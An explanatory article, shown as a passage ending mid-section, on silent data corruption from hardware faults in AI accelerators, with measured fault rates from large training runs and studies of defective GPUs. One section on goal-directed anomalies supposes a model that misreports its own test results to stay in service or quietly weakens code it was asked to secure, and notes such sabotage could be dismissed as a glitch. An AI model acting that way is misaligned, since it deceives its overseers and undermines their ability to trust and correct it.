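# Hardware Faults and Anomalous Behavior in AI Models

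## How a hardware fault can change what a model does

A hardware fault is a physical failure in a computer chip, such as a transistor that switches too slowly or a memory cell that loses its charge. Many faults have no effect, and many others crash the program. A few cause the chip to produce a wrong number without signaling an error, so the software keeps using the number as if it were right. Engineers call this silent data corruption. It matters for AI models because a trained model is a very large collection of numbers, and training and running one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. That arithmetic runs on specialized chips called accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

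A faulty chip can change what a model writes if it produces a wrong number at certain points in the model's computation. Researchers watch models for signs of deception, sabotage and other aims that nobody gave them, and odd output caused by a hardware fault might at first be mistaken for one of those signs.

### The numbers inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that hold everything it has learned. This includes any dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain situations.

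Activations are the intermediate results that the network computes from its weights and a given input. Each layer computes new activations from the previous layer's, mostly by multiplying large matrices, and the software discards most of them once the next layer has used them.

Gradients are computed only during training. Each weight's gradient measures whether the model's error on some training text would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly, and how fast. A program called the optimizer then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. At intervals, the training software saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the training state.

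A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each pass through the network scores every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, while sampling picks at random, favoring tokens with higher scores. Because sampling makes a model give different answers to the same question even on healthy hardware, two different answers are not evidence of a fault. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, switched sampling off for this reason when they simulated faults.

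### Kinds of fault and how they end

A soft error is a one-time error in working hardware. It can happen when a cosmic-ray particle or an alpha particle strikes the silicon and frees electric charge, which flips a stored bit. The charge needed to flip a bit has fallen as transistors have shrunk (*V-ABFT*, 2026). *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lists temperature and voltage swings as causes. The chip has no lasting damage, and repeating the calculation gives the correct result.

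A persistent defect is lasting damage to a chip or a flaw in it. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) trace such defects to flaws that factory testing misses, weak structures that fail early in use, and wear. Some defects hold a point in the circuit at 0 or 1 whatever the input. Others slow a signal so that it arrives after the next part of the circuit has read its input. A chip with this kind of delay may compute correctly at most voltages and clock speeds but produce errors at a few, which makes the defect hard to catch. The computer architect Dimitris Gizopoulos writes on the blog Computer Architecture Today that a defect causes no errors until a program uses the defective unit while the defect is active. Counting the defective chips in a data center therefore does not measure how many wrong results they produce.

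Either kind of fault can end in several ways. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, a study with co-authors at the GPU maker NVIDIA, take their categories from the Open Compute Project, an industry body:

- A masked (or benign) fault leaves the program's output unaffected.
- A corrected error is one that the hardware notices and repairs.
- A detected but unrecoverable error is one that the hardware notices and cannot repair.
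- Silent data corruption is a wrong result with no signal at all.

Hardware faults are often masked, meaning they don't change the output. The program may overwrite a damaged value before reading it, or rounding may absorb the difference. In a language model, token selection can also mask a fault. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) explain in *From Token Changes to Task Failures* that under greedy decoding, a disturbance changes the output only at a step where it reverses the order of the two most likely tokens, which happens mostly where the two were nearly tied.

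Whether a fault counts as masked also depends on what the experimenter measures. Chai and colleagues class any changed token as silent data corruption, even if the answer is still correct, while Huang and colleagues score whether the model still gets the task right. The same fault could count as corruption in the first study and as harmless in the second, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

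### What error-correcting code protects

The main hardware defense is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. The common version can repair any single flipped bit in a block and detect, but not repair, any two. According to NVIDIA, ECC on its H100 accelerator covers the main memory, both levels of cache, and the register files, which hold numbers just before and after a calculation. Not every accelerator has protection this broad.

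Error-correcting code (ECC) protects stored numbers, but some errors escape it. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) lists errors that arise during a computation, errors on communication paths without their own protection, and memory errors that flip three or more bits in one block. The first kind matters most for AI, since accelerators devote so much of their circuitry to arithmetic. If a faulty multiplier produces a wrong product, the memory computes check bits for that wrong product and stores both together. The check bits will keep matching, because ECC only checks whether a number has changed since it was stored.

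### One weight, one flipped bit

How much damage a flipped bit does depends on which bit it is. Many models use a number format called bfloat16, which has sixteen bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale of the number) and seven for the fraction (its finer digits). If *s* is the sign bit, *e* the exponent bits read as a whole number and *f* the fraction bits read the same way, the value of an ordinary number is

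(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 127) × (1 + *f*/128).

The weight 0.5 has *s* = 0, *e* = 126 and *f* = 0, since 2^(−1) is 0.5. Flipping one bit at a time gives:

| Bit flipped | Sign, exponent, fraction | New value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | about 0.504 |
| highest fraction bit | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| sign bit | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
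| lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1.0 |
| second-highest exponent bit | 0 00111110 0000000 | about 2.7 × 10^(−20) |
| highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same starting value and works out the general limits. Flipping one fraction bit never changes a number by more than half its size, and even flipping all seven changes it by less than its full size. Flipping the sign bit changes it by exactly twice its size. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the number by 2 raised to a power, which is 1 for the lowest exponent bit and doubles with each higher bit, up to 128.

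The effect also depends on the direction of the flip. Changing an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes the number larger in magnitude, while changing it from 1 to 0 moves the number toward zero, so the number can't change by more than its own size. The highest exponent bit is 0 in any value smaller than 2 in magnitude, so flipping that bit in such a weight always makes the weight larger, which is the dangerous direction. If the weight were 1.0 instead of 0.5, the flip would give infinity. Arithmetic on infinities can produce NaN ("not a number"), the marker for an invalid result, and nearly every calculation with a NaN input also returns NaN.

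A single bit flip is the standard textbook case, and it describes a particle hitting a memory cell fairly well, but it describes a defect in a chip's logic less well. Tung and colleagues simulated such defects in a detailed model of a data-center GPU and found that single-bit flips made up less than 40 percent of the flip events. About half of all the wrong values were zeros, and exponent bits flipped less often than fraction bits. A broken arithmetic unit can produce the jump to 10^38, but it will more often produce a less extreme value.

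### Four routes from a fault to behavior

A wrong number from the chip can reach the model's output in four main ways, which differ most in how long the effect lasts.

The longest-lasting changes begin in training. Tyagi and colleagues distinguish an error in an activation, which the network uses once and discards, from an error in a weight's gradient, which goes directly into the model's parameters. Large training runs spread the work over thousands of accelerators that pool their gradients at every step. Engineers at Meta explain that if a corrupted gradient is still within the normal numeric range, the other machines use it as if it were correct, so one faulty chip affects the update for the whole cluster. An activation error can also reach the weights indirectly, because the software computes gradients from activations.

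The next checkpoint then contains the damage, and so does every copy of the model made from it. Nothing in the file marks the affected weights. The damage may shrink, because later training steps keep adjusting the same weights. *TrainSDC* (2026) distinguishes errors that fade from errors that bias later updates and do lasting harm, and warns that the error causing the biggest immediate jump is not necessarily the most harmful. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues saw weights trained on real defective machines drift away from those of an identical run on healthy hardware.

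Training also has a partial safeguard that wasn't designed for fault tolerance. Ko and colleagues note that training software often does its fast arithmetic in sixteen bits while keeping a "master" copy of the weights in thirty-two. If the software makes a fresh sixteen-bit copy from the master at each step, a bit flip in the working copy can spoil that step's gradients, but the next copy replaces the damaged weight.

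After training, a company loads the finished weights into many accelerators to answer users. If a weight is corrupted in one of these copies, the checkpoint on disk and the other copies are unaffected. But until someone reloads the damaged copy, every request that reaches it runs on the altered weight, in effect a slightly different model under the same name. ECC makes this less likely because it repairs a single flipped bit in memory. Errors can still occur in memory without ECC, and ECC may not repair larger groups of flips or errors introduced on the way into memory.

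A third way a fault can change a model's behavior is by corrupting its stored record of the conversation. When a model reads a prompt, it computes two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which later steps use to refer back to that token. The software keeps them in memory (the KV cache) and, as Huang and colleagues describe, reuses them in every later pass. A wrong cached value can therefore influence every token from then on, but the effect usually ends with the conversation. An exception can arise when a service puts the same standing instructions before every user's message, as many do, and computes the cached values for those instructions only once to save work. Yamamoto and Matsuura point out that in vLLM, a widely used serving program, all requests with the same opening text read a single physical copy of those values, and a copy in frequent use stays in memory.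 An error in that copy can reach many users' conversations.

The briefest case is a wrong activation while the model is answering. It affects one pass through the network, which produces one token. Huang and colleagues observe that if the token is the same as it would have been anyway, generation continues normally, provided the error did not also enter the cache. If the token changes, it can change the rest of the answer, especially when it comes early, because each new token depends on all those before it. The later text may be fluent and consistent with the mistake, even though every calculation after the fault was correct. The fault is over in a fraction of a second, but its effect lasts for the rest of the response, or longer if the model is working as an agent and has meanwhile edited a file or sent a message.

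These durations describe how long a single wrong number lasts, not how long the chip keeps producing errors. A soft error happens once, so reloading the weights or starting a new conversation clears it, unless it has been saved in a checkpoint. A persistent defect continues to cause new ones, so reloading clean weights onto the same accelerator removes the existing error but does not prevent the next.

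### Goal-directed anomalies

A goal-directed anomaly is unexpected behavior that appears to serve an aim nobody gave the model. For example, a model might misreport its own test results in a way that keeps it in service, or quietly weaken code it was asked to secure. Misstating a sum would not count, because it doesn't appear to serve an aim. The definition includes "appears" because an observer sees only the behavior, and its cause could be a disposition in the weights, an ordinary mistake, a software bug, or in principle a wrong number from a chip.

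Anyone trying to tell these causes apart needs to know how often hardware faults change a model's weights or outputs, and whether the effects of a fault can be confused with those of a disposition. A change caused by a fault might look like a disposition and lead investigators to search for a motive when the cause was a faulty multiplier circuit. It could also hide a disposition, either by suppressing the behavior during a test or by giving people a convenient reason to dismiss real sabotage as a glitch.

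## How often silent errors and soft errors occur

Silent data corruption became widely discussed in 2021, when Meta published "Silent Data Corruptions at Scale" and Google published "Cores that don't count." Both papers are about CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. Both companies run enough servers to see a rare fault many times. Meta first noticed frequent silent corruption in its fleet in 2016 and expanded its detection work in 2018. In one case, a single wrong computation made rows of data disappear from an application built on Spark, a program for processing large data sets.

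Figures for AI accelerators came later, mostly from companies training large language models. Some companies count interrupted jobs, while others count corrupted training steps, confirmed incidents or defective chips. Where possible, the comparisons below use GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so 10,000 GPUs running for a day use 240,000 GPU-hours.

### Silent corruption in training runs

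The simplest count comes from the training of Llama 3, Meta's family of language models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of work on the largest of them, on about 16,000 H100 GPUs. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in that period, and Meta attributed 6 of the stops (1.4 percent) to silent data corruption. The conversion takes three steps:

1. 54 days × 24 hours = 1,296 hours
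2. 1,296 hours × 16,000 GPUs ≈ 20.7 million GPU-hours
3. 20.7 million GPU-hours ÷ 6 incidents ≈ 3.5 million GPU-hours per incident

For a cluster of that size, this means one incident every nine days. But that rate is based on only six incidents. If incidents occur independently and at random, a count of six is compatible with a true average of about 2 to 13, or between one incident per 9.4 million GPU-hours and one per 1.6 million.

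The count also leaves out any corruption that didn't interrupt the job, but it may include a few interruptions with other causes, since Meta lists silent corruption among its "suspected" hardware problems. Meta's engineers saw few loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training error) and never had to intervene to stop training from diverging. Any corruption they missed therefore didn't visibly destabilize training, but it could still have changed the weights.

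Google's first published figure is less specific. *Gemini* (2023), which describes the first Gemini models, says that at the scale of their training, Google could "expect SDC events to impact training every week or two." *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later cited this as a rate that Google had observed, but Google had only stated an expectation. The figure also can't be converted to a rate per chip-hour, because Google described the hardware for its largest model only as a large fleet of TPUs.

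Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports measured rates from a training run on several groups of 8,960 TPUs each. The software immediately repeated any training step with suspicious metrics. It repeated about 0.25 percent of all steps and confirmed hardware corruption in 6 percent of those. Confirmed corruption therefore occurred in about 0.015 percent of all steps, or 1 in 6,700.

This figure counts steps, and a single faulty chip can corrupt several of them before the software removes it from the job, which Google says usually takes a few minutes. The figure leaves out corrupted steps whose metrics looked normal, because the software had no reason to repeat them. Google does not give the length of a step, so the figure can't be converted to time. As an illustration, if a step took 10 seconds, there would be one confirmed corrupted step about every 18.5 hours, and if it took 30 seconds, one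 about every 2.3 days.

In the Gemini 2.5 training run, only about 6 percent of the steps repeated because of suspicious metrics involved hardware corruption, even though the system was built to look for faulty chips and hardware failures of all kinds interrupted training several times an hour. That proportion describes anomalies in training metrics, so it doesn't carry over to odd behavior in a finished model.

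### ByteDance's 35 million GPU-hours

The most informative figures come from ByteDance. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks selected calculations while a model trains and confirms suspected errors by comparing two runs of the same calculation. In 35 million GPU-hours of ByteDance's own training jobs, AEGIS confirmed 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. Only 3 of the incidents caused a failure that engineers could have seen without AEGIS, such as an unexpected NaN, and training continued in the other 15.

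Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours is a rate of one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would average one incident about every 8 days.

This is nearly twice the Llama 3 rate, but the Llama 3 count includes only corruption that stopped the job, whereas AEGIS was searching for corruption that left it running. A fairer comparison counts only ByteDance's 3 visible failures, which gives one per 11.7 million GPU-hours, less than a third of Meta's rate. With only 6 events at Meta and 3 at ByteDance, the difference could easily be chance. The two companies may also have used different criteria to separate hardware errors from unexplained crashes.

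| What the figure counts | GPU-hours per event | On 10,000 GPUs, one every | On 100,000 GPUs, one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions attributed to silent corruption (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 3.5 million | 14 days | 35 hours |
| All confirmed incidents (Lei and colleagues) | 1.9 million | 8 days | 19 hours |
| Incidents in the first half of the deployment | 1.3 million | 5.6 days | 13 hours |
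| Incidents in the second half | 3.5 million | 15 days | 35 hours |
| Incidents that caused a visible failure | 11.7 million | 49 days | 4.9 days |

The last three rows also use ByteDance's data. AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and 5 in the second, and the table assumes that each half had the same number of GPU-hours. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to removing faulty GPUs. That explanation fits their finding that every incident came from a persistent defect and could be reproduced on the same GPU. But even at a constant underlying rate, 18 independent incidents would split at least this unevenly by chance about one time in ten.

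Removing faulty GPUs is also unlikely to bring the rate to zero, because working GPUs develop defects with age. Zheng and colleagues, who also studied ByteDance's hardware, found that only a quarter of confirmed defects showed up in testing before deployment. Another quarter appeared within two months of use, 10 percent within six months, and 40 percent at around one year.

The number of incidents in a model's training depends on the total GPU-hours used, not on the size of the cluster. At the AEGIS average, 35 million GPU-hours of training would include about 18 incidents, whether on 10,000 GPUs for almost five months or on 100,000 GPUs for two weeks. A larger cluster would have more incidents if it also did more total work. A 90-day run on 100,000 GPUs uses 216 million GPU-hours, which would mean about 111 incidents at the AEGIS average and about 62 at the rate from the second half of the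 deployment. If the proportion of visible incidents were the same as at ByteDance, only about 10 to 20 of them would cause a failure that anyone noticed.

These projections assume that the larger cluster has the same share of defective chips and runs similar calculations. They also assume that something like AEGIS is removing those chips. Without it, a defective GPU could keep corrupting the training run for weeks.

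A single incident may involve many wrong values, and the time between repeat errors on a defective GPU ranged from seconds to days. The average of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours does not describe a typical GPU, because all 18 confirmed incidents occurred on 13 GPUs and nearly all the GPUs had none.

AEGIS misses some corruption. To limit the slowdown, it applies some checks to only a sample of calculations, and it doesn't cover every type of calculation. Lei and colleagues looked for missed cases by periodically repeating whole training tasks and investigating unexplained crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, which had made its error in a part of the model that AEGIS doesn't check. They say they can't rule out others. The 18 incidents also leave out unconfirmed warnings, such as six over one month from a single GPU that existing diagnostic tools could not confirm as faulty.

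ByteDance had stress-tested all of these GPUs before deploying them, so its rate describes defects that those tests missed. A company with weaker initial testing might see a higher rate. The manufacturer's thorough diagnostics detected only 2 of the 8 machines with confirmed corruption that were available for closer examination.

### Why "one fault per thousand devices" is not a rate

Meta has reported that silent data corruption now occurs at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips from soft errors.

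One per thousand is the share of devices that are faulty, which suggests that a data center with 100,000 accelerators has about 100 faulty ones. It doesn't measure how many wrong results those 100 will produce in a day or a year.

Converting Meta's figure to an hourly rate would require two more numbers: the period over which Meta counted the faults, and how often a defective chip makes a mistake. The period matters because defects appear throughout a chip's life, so the longer a company looks, the larger the share of chips it finds defective. Some defective chips also make mistakes far more often than others. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the exact work that had exposed each defective GPU, the worst ones gave a wrong result every time, while the most elusive did so in one of every 100 million repeats (0.000001 percent). The same number of defective chips could therefore cause constant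 trouble or go unnoticed for years.

An incident rate per GPU-hour also can't be converted into a share of faulty GPUs without knowing how many GPUs were used. The AEGIS data include 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. That is 1.3 per thousand if the hours came from 10,000 GPUs, but 0.26 per thousand if they came from 50,000 GPUs, each used for a fifth as long. The incident rate per GPU-hour is the same in both cases.

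Meta's figure for soft errors is even harder to interpret without a time period. A persistent defect belongs to a particular chip, so the share of chips with one is meaningful, but a soft error can occur in any healthy chip, and nearly every chip will have had one given enough time. The comparison still supports Meta's broader point that defects cause far more silent corruption in its fleet than cosmic rays do.

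Zheng and colleagues report that their diagnostic system had found 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance, but they describe the fleet only as a large production cluster, so readers can't calculate a share or a rate from that count. Generic hardware tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective GPUs, so the count also depends heavily on how the company searches for them.

### What memory-error logs record

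Soft errors are harder to count because many systems don't log the most common ones, which are single flipped bits that error-correcting code (ECC) repairs. When ECC detects an error it can't repair, the GPU reports it to a log. Silent errors are never logged. Error logs therefore mostly record detected errors, which usually stop the program instead of changing what a model writes.

The best recent study of such logs covers Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 11.7 million GPU-hours of records from 448 A100 GPUs and 608 of the newer H100s. An earlier version, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), reports 34 uncorrectable memory errors on the A100s in 895 days and 24 on the H100s in 146 days. Dividing the GPU-hours by these counts gives one error per 283,271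 hours on an A100 and one per 88,768 hours on an H100.

An H100 thus had such errors about 3.2 times as often, mostly because it has 2.4 times as much memory (96 gigabytes against 40). Per gigabyte, the average time between errors was only 24 percent shorter on the H100. Cui and colleagues suggest that the rest of the difference may come from the H100's lower signaling voltage and the difficulty of cooling its more densely stacked memory, but they did not test either idea.

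At the H100 rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an uncorrectable memory error about every 9 hours, and a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every 53 minutes. The rate was lower in the Llama 3 training run, where faults in the GPUs' main memory caused 72 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one per 288,000 GPU-hours. Memory faults still caused twelve times as many interruptions as were attributed to silent corruption.

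The term "uncorrectable" in the Delta logs is slightly misleading, because NVIDIA's software applies it both to two flipped bits in the same block and to repeated single-bit errors at the same memory location. ECC can repair each of those single-bit errors. On the A100s, 33 of the 34 uncorrectable errors were repeated single-bit errors, while on the H100s 17 of the 24 were double-bit errors. A repeated error at one location is more likely to come from a damaged memory cell than from a series of particle strikes. The Delta figures therefore mix soft errors with persistent defects, and the logs do not separate them.

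A few bad GPUs may account for much of the H100 total. A GPU replaces a bad row of memory with a spare, but in 8 of the 24 H100 errors this failed because no spares were left. Staff replaced two H100s for this reason. The H100s had also been in use for less than five months and were part of a combined processor, the GH200 Superchip. Cui and colleagues caution that H100s sold as separate units may behave differently.

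After an uncorrectable error, the GPU tries to contain the damage by ending any program that was using the affected memory. Cui and colleagues estimate that containment and row replacement together limited the effects of 92 percent of these errors on the H100s. Apart from a few types of error that programs sometimes survived, nearly every GPU error that hit a running program made it fail. These failures are expensive for the cluster's operators, but they also keep the stopped program from producing strange text.

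Memory errors that ECC fails to detect are more worrying, and ByteDance's two studies disagree on whether they occur in practice. Zheng and colleagues say that ECC protected the memory in the cases they studied and that memory did not cause the corruption. Lei and colleagues traced the corruption in one of the eight machines they examined closely to memory that flipped single bits without triggering ECC. ECC should repair such errors, and they suspect that it had failed. This case shows that memory can be faulty even when the error log is clean, but one machine is too few to estimate how often this happens.

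### Accelerators in a proton beam

Researchers can measure soft errors directly by aiming a particle accelerator's beam at a working chip. In minutes, the beam causes as many upsets as the chip would otherwise have in months or years. Comparing the chip's results with the correct ones reveals silent errors that would not appear in any log.

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) outlines Project Suncatcher, Google's proposal to run AI on satellites powered by sunlight. To find out whether its TPUs could work in space, Google placed a Trillium TPU in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis, while the chip ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The team measured the absorbed radiation dose in rads.

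The results again depend on the kind of error:

- **Corrected errors.** The team could not count these reliably, because the memory reports single-bit repairs only after they pass a threshold set by its manufacturer.
- **Detected errors.** The chip had one uncorrectable memory error for every 44 rads, averaged over 203 events.
- **Silent errors.** The chip silently corrupted its results once for every 14.4 to 20 rads, depending on the program.

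Silent errors were two to three times as frequent as uncorrectable memory errors. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that the silent errors came mainly from the chip's logic circuits and small on-chip memory, not from the large main memory that ECC protects.

The team estimated that a shielded TPU in orbit would absorb about 150 rads a year. At one silent error per 17 rads, each chip would have about 9 errors a year, or one roughly every 41 days. A chip answering one request per second would handle about 3.6 million requests between errors, which the team rounds to about one failure per 3 million requests. They consider this rate probably acceptable for answering requests, but say the effect on training needs more study.

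The estimate of 1 in 3 million applies only to space. Earth's atmosphere blocks most of the radiation that a satellite would receive, so the rate on the ground should be much lower. The beam results imply one silent error for every 110 to 160 million protons passing through each square centimeter of the chip. An engineer could combine that figure with the number of particles reaching a data center to calculate the rate there, but would have to allow for differences in the type and energy of the particles. The Suncatcher paper does not attempt this calculation.

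The orbital estimate also covers only soft errors in a healthy chip. It leaves out persistent defects, which caused every incident AEGIS confirmed. It was calculated from radiation dose rather than by counting wrong answers, and in a language model, some of the soft errors would have left the chosen words unchanged.

ByteDance's data provide a rough check on how common silent soft errors are on the ground. AEGIS can catch a soft error in a calculation it checks, because the affected run will differ from the healthy one. All 18 of its confirmed incidents were repeatable, so it confirmed no silent soft errors in 35 million GPU-hours. If AEGIS had checked every calculation, finding none would suggest a rate below about one per 12 million GPU-hours, with 95 percent confidence. Since it checked only some, the true rate could be higher. The result is consistent with Meta's view that most silent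 corruption comes from defective chips.

### Wrong answers in deployed models

The rates of silent corruption above were all measured in training runs or laboratory beam tests. Meta warns that silent errors during serving can affect thousands of people and get past rules meant to protect privacy or data integrity, but none of the works discussed here gives a rate of corrupted answers for a fleet of accelerators serving users.

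Errors are harder to measure in serving than in training, partly because serving lacks the warning signs available in training. In a training run, thousands of accelerators contribute to a single result, and engineers monitor metrics that they expect to change smoothly. A corrupted value can disturb those metrics. In serving, each accelerator or small group of accelerators answers separate requests, and there is usually no correct answer to check the output against. If a defective chip makes an answer slightly worse, the user may assume that the model made an ordinary mistake.

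Training also repeats some calculations, so checking them takes little extra compute. To save memory, training software often discards activations and recomputes them when it needs them for the gradients. AEGIS compares the two results, and this kind of check found 12 of its 18 incidents. Serving doesn't compute gradients, so it doesn't repeat these calculations. A company could compute some answers twice on different chips, but each repeated answer would take as much compute as a new one.

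Even then, a difference between the two answers would not prove that a chip was faulty. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. Serving software may change that order when it groups requests differently. Before blaming the hardware, an investigator would have to reproduce the original grouping and settings, including any random choices of words. ByteDance made its training runs repeat exactly by fixing the order of calculation and communication throughout the job.

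Tracing an error to a particular chip also takes a lot of resources. Meta says this requires detailed monitoring at each stage of the computation, and that engineers can't use the affected cluster until they find the faulty machine. Large errors are easier to catch, but small ones can take extensive debugging. An investigation can involve hundreds of engineers.

The AEGIS rate may not hold for serving, even though the same kinds of GPU do both training and serving. Many defects cause errors only with particular operations and input values, so a GPU that makes errors in training may never make them while answering questions, or the reverse. The AEGIS rate also counts incidents in a fleet where engineers remove faulty GPUs after finding them. A GPU with an undetected defect could stay in service for months, and the number of wrong answers it gave would depend on how often the defect was triggered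 and how many requests it received. A serving fleet could therefore have fewer defective chips than a training cluster and still produce far more corrupted results.

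## What defective chips do to calculations and to trained models

Researchers rarely get to train a model on a chip they know is faulty. Manufacturers filter out most defective parts, and data centers repair or discard the ones they find later. Ma and colleagues at Harvard and Amazon could borrow their defective machines only briefly before technicians repaired them and returned them to service.

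The most detailed evidence comes from engineers at ByteDance, who examined the errors that defective GPUs produce, and researchers at Amazon, who compared models trained on defective machines with models trained on healthy ones.

### What 23 defective GPUs got wrong

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters by repeating the same calculations on them and on healthy GPUs. Ten of the 23 had failed numerical checks in offline tests based on real training work, and the other 13 had interrupted training jobs. The sample therefore leaves out any GPU whose errors were too small or too rare to cause a failed test or interrupt a job.

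Most of ByteDance's confirmed defects appeared only after deployment. GPUs that started making errors usually made them more often over time. The manufacturer suspects that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the computing circuits. Engineers at Meta (2025) warn that a device may start failing its checks only after months of use.

The errors turned up in many kinds of calculation. For each GPU, Zheng and colleagues recorded the operation in which they first caught a wrong result. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

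| Operation | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 4 |
| Mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few specialized parts of the network | 4 |
| Attention, which combines information from different tokens | 3 |
| Normalization, which rescales activations | 2 |
| Linear layer | 2 |
| Scatter, which copies values to listed positions | 2 |
| Averaging | 2 |
| Several operations fused into one | 2 |
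| Other in-house operations | 2 |

Some of these operations are bookkeeping, and an error there is more likely to crash the program than to change the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the software counts how many tokens will go to each part of the network and divides the data to match. On one GPU, an error in this step meant the counts no longer matched the data, and the program crashed a few lines later, in correct code. In another case, a faulty remainder calculation produced a position outside the model's table of tokens, and the program crashed.

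Errors also depended on the number format. Zheng and colleagues tested six formats on each of the four GPUs that had failed at matrix multiplication. All four gave correct results in the sixteen-bit formats, bfloat16 and float16, but each failed with 32-bit numbers, 64-bit numbers or both. Two also failed with eight-bit integers and with TF32, a shortened 32-bit format. Zheng and colleagues suggest that circuits for longer numbers fail more often because they are larger and more complex. Four GPUs are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a chip can correctly perform the sixteen-bit arithmetic that makes up most of training and still make errors in steps that need more precision.

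Whether an error occurred also depended on the input values. Zheng and colleagues repeated a matrix multiplication on three defective GPUs with inputs of different sizes, counting any result that was off by even one bit as an error. With 32-bit numbers, two of the GPUs made errors across the whole range of inputs, while the third did so only in certain bands. With 64-bit numbers, one GPU got every result wrong and took 50 times as long as normal, and another got less than 1 percent wrong.

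Errors from a defect of this kind tend to recur when the chip repeats the same operation on similar numbers, though on some GPUs they do so only very rarely. A particle strike, by contrast, can affect any calculation. Meta's engineers also find that silent errors depend on the data, and point out that nobody can test every possible input.

The size of the errors varied widely. On one GPU the average error stayed below 0.001, although Zheng and colleagues don't say whether they measured it relative to the correct value. On another it was on the order of 10,000. Small errors are harder to catch because later steps can absorb them or pass them on without producing an obvious outlier.

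Clock speeds, temperatures, status registers and memory error counts all looked the same on defective and healthy GPUs. The training loss (the model's error on its training text) was also a poor indicator of defects. Wrong values appeared in the calculations well before the loss changed, and in one comparison, moving a job from 64 healthy GPUs to 128 changed the loss more than a defective GPU did.

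### Faults traced to their source

Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, closely examined eight faulty machines. Three made errors in attention, three in matrix multiplication, one in normalization and one in memory.

The team traced one of the matrix multiplication faults to a single execution unit on the chip. The wrong numbers in the 768 by 2,048 output grid appeared mostly in groups of four at fixed intervals. The software splits a large multiplication into small blocks and assigns them to many execution units, so this regular pattern suggested that one unit was at fault. The team had the program report which unit had computed each wrong number, and it was always unit 94.

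Unit 94 has matrix cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers at once, and vector cores, which do more general arithmetic. Given the same inputs, its matrix cores produced wrong results and its vector cores produced correct ones. The failing instruction took inputs in bfloat16, a sixteen-bit format. Defects in sixteen-bit arithmetic therefore do occur, although all four of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs handled bfloat16 correctly.

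Rerunning a training job can easily miss a defect. Lei and colleagues used another defective GPU to train a small language model 50 times under identical settings with nanoGPT, an open-source training program. The loss followed a different course in only one run. If one in 50 were the true rate, an investigator who repeated the run ten times would have about an 82 percent chance of seeing nothing unusual.

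The team traced this fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated that operation 920,000 times. The correct answer was −8.58 × 10^20, but the GPU occasionally returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. An infinity often spreads and becomes noticeable, but a value near zero can pass for an ordinary result. When the team made the inputs larger or smaller, the errors occurred only within certain ranges.

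Lei and colleagues estimate the error rate at 2 in a billion. That rate must be per something smaller than a whole repetition, perhaps per output number, because even three wrong results in 920,000 repetitions would be more than three per million.

The memory fault changed one bit of a stored 32-bit intermediate value from 0 to 1 before the training software read it back to compute gradients. ECC did not detect the change. Lei and colleagues also describe a GPU, possibly the same one, that a diagnostic tool had flagged for faulty memory. After a restart, the GPU passed every offline test, but a month later it was corrupting results again and the tool reported the same fault.

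Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as a source, perhaps because the two teams examined different GPUs. But the teams are not independent. Both worked on ByteDance's hardware, the papers share six authors, and Lei and colleagues call the other project "our in-house study." Some of the same GPUs could appear in both papers. Their agreement, for instance that errors depend on the input and come from lasting defects, is therefore closer to one company's experience than to two separate confirmations. Meta's account gives some outside support on input dependence and aging.

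### Training the same model on two machines

Ma and colleagues measured what defects do to a model during training. They obtained 15 machines, each with several accelerators, that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. Some had passed the tests when new and started to fail after a period of training work.

The team paired each defective machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, with the same data in the same order. They used a compiler that fixes the order of every operation and confirmed that all 15 healthy machines produced identical results. Any difference within a pair therefore came from the defect.

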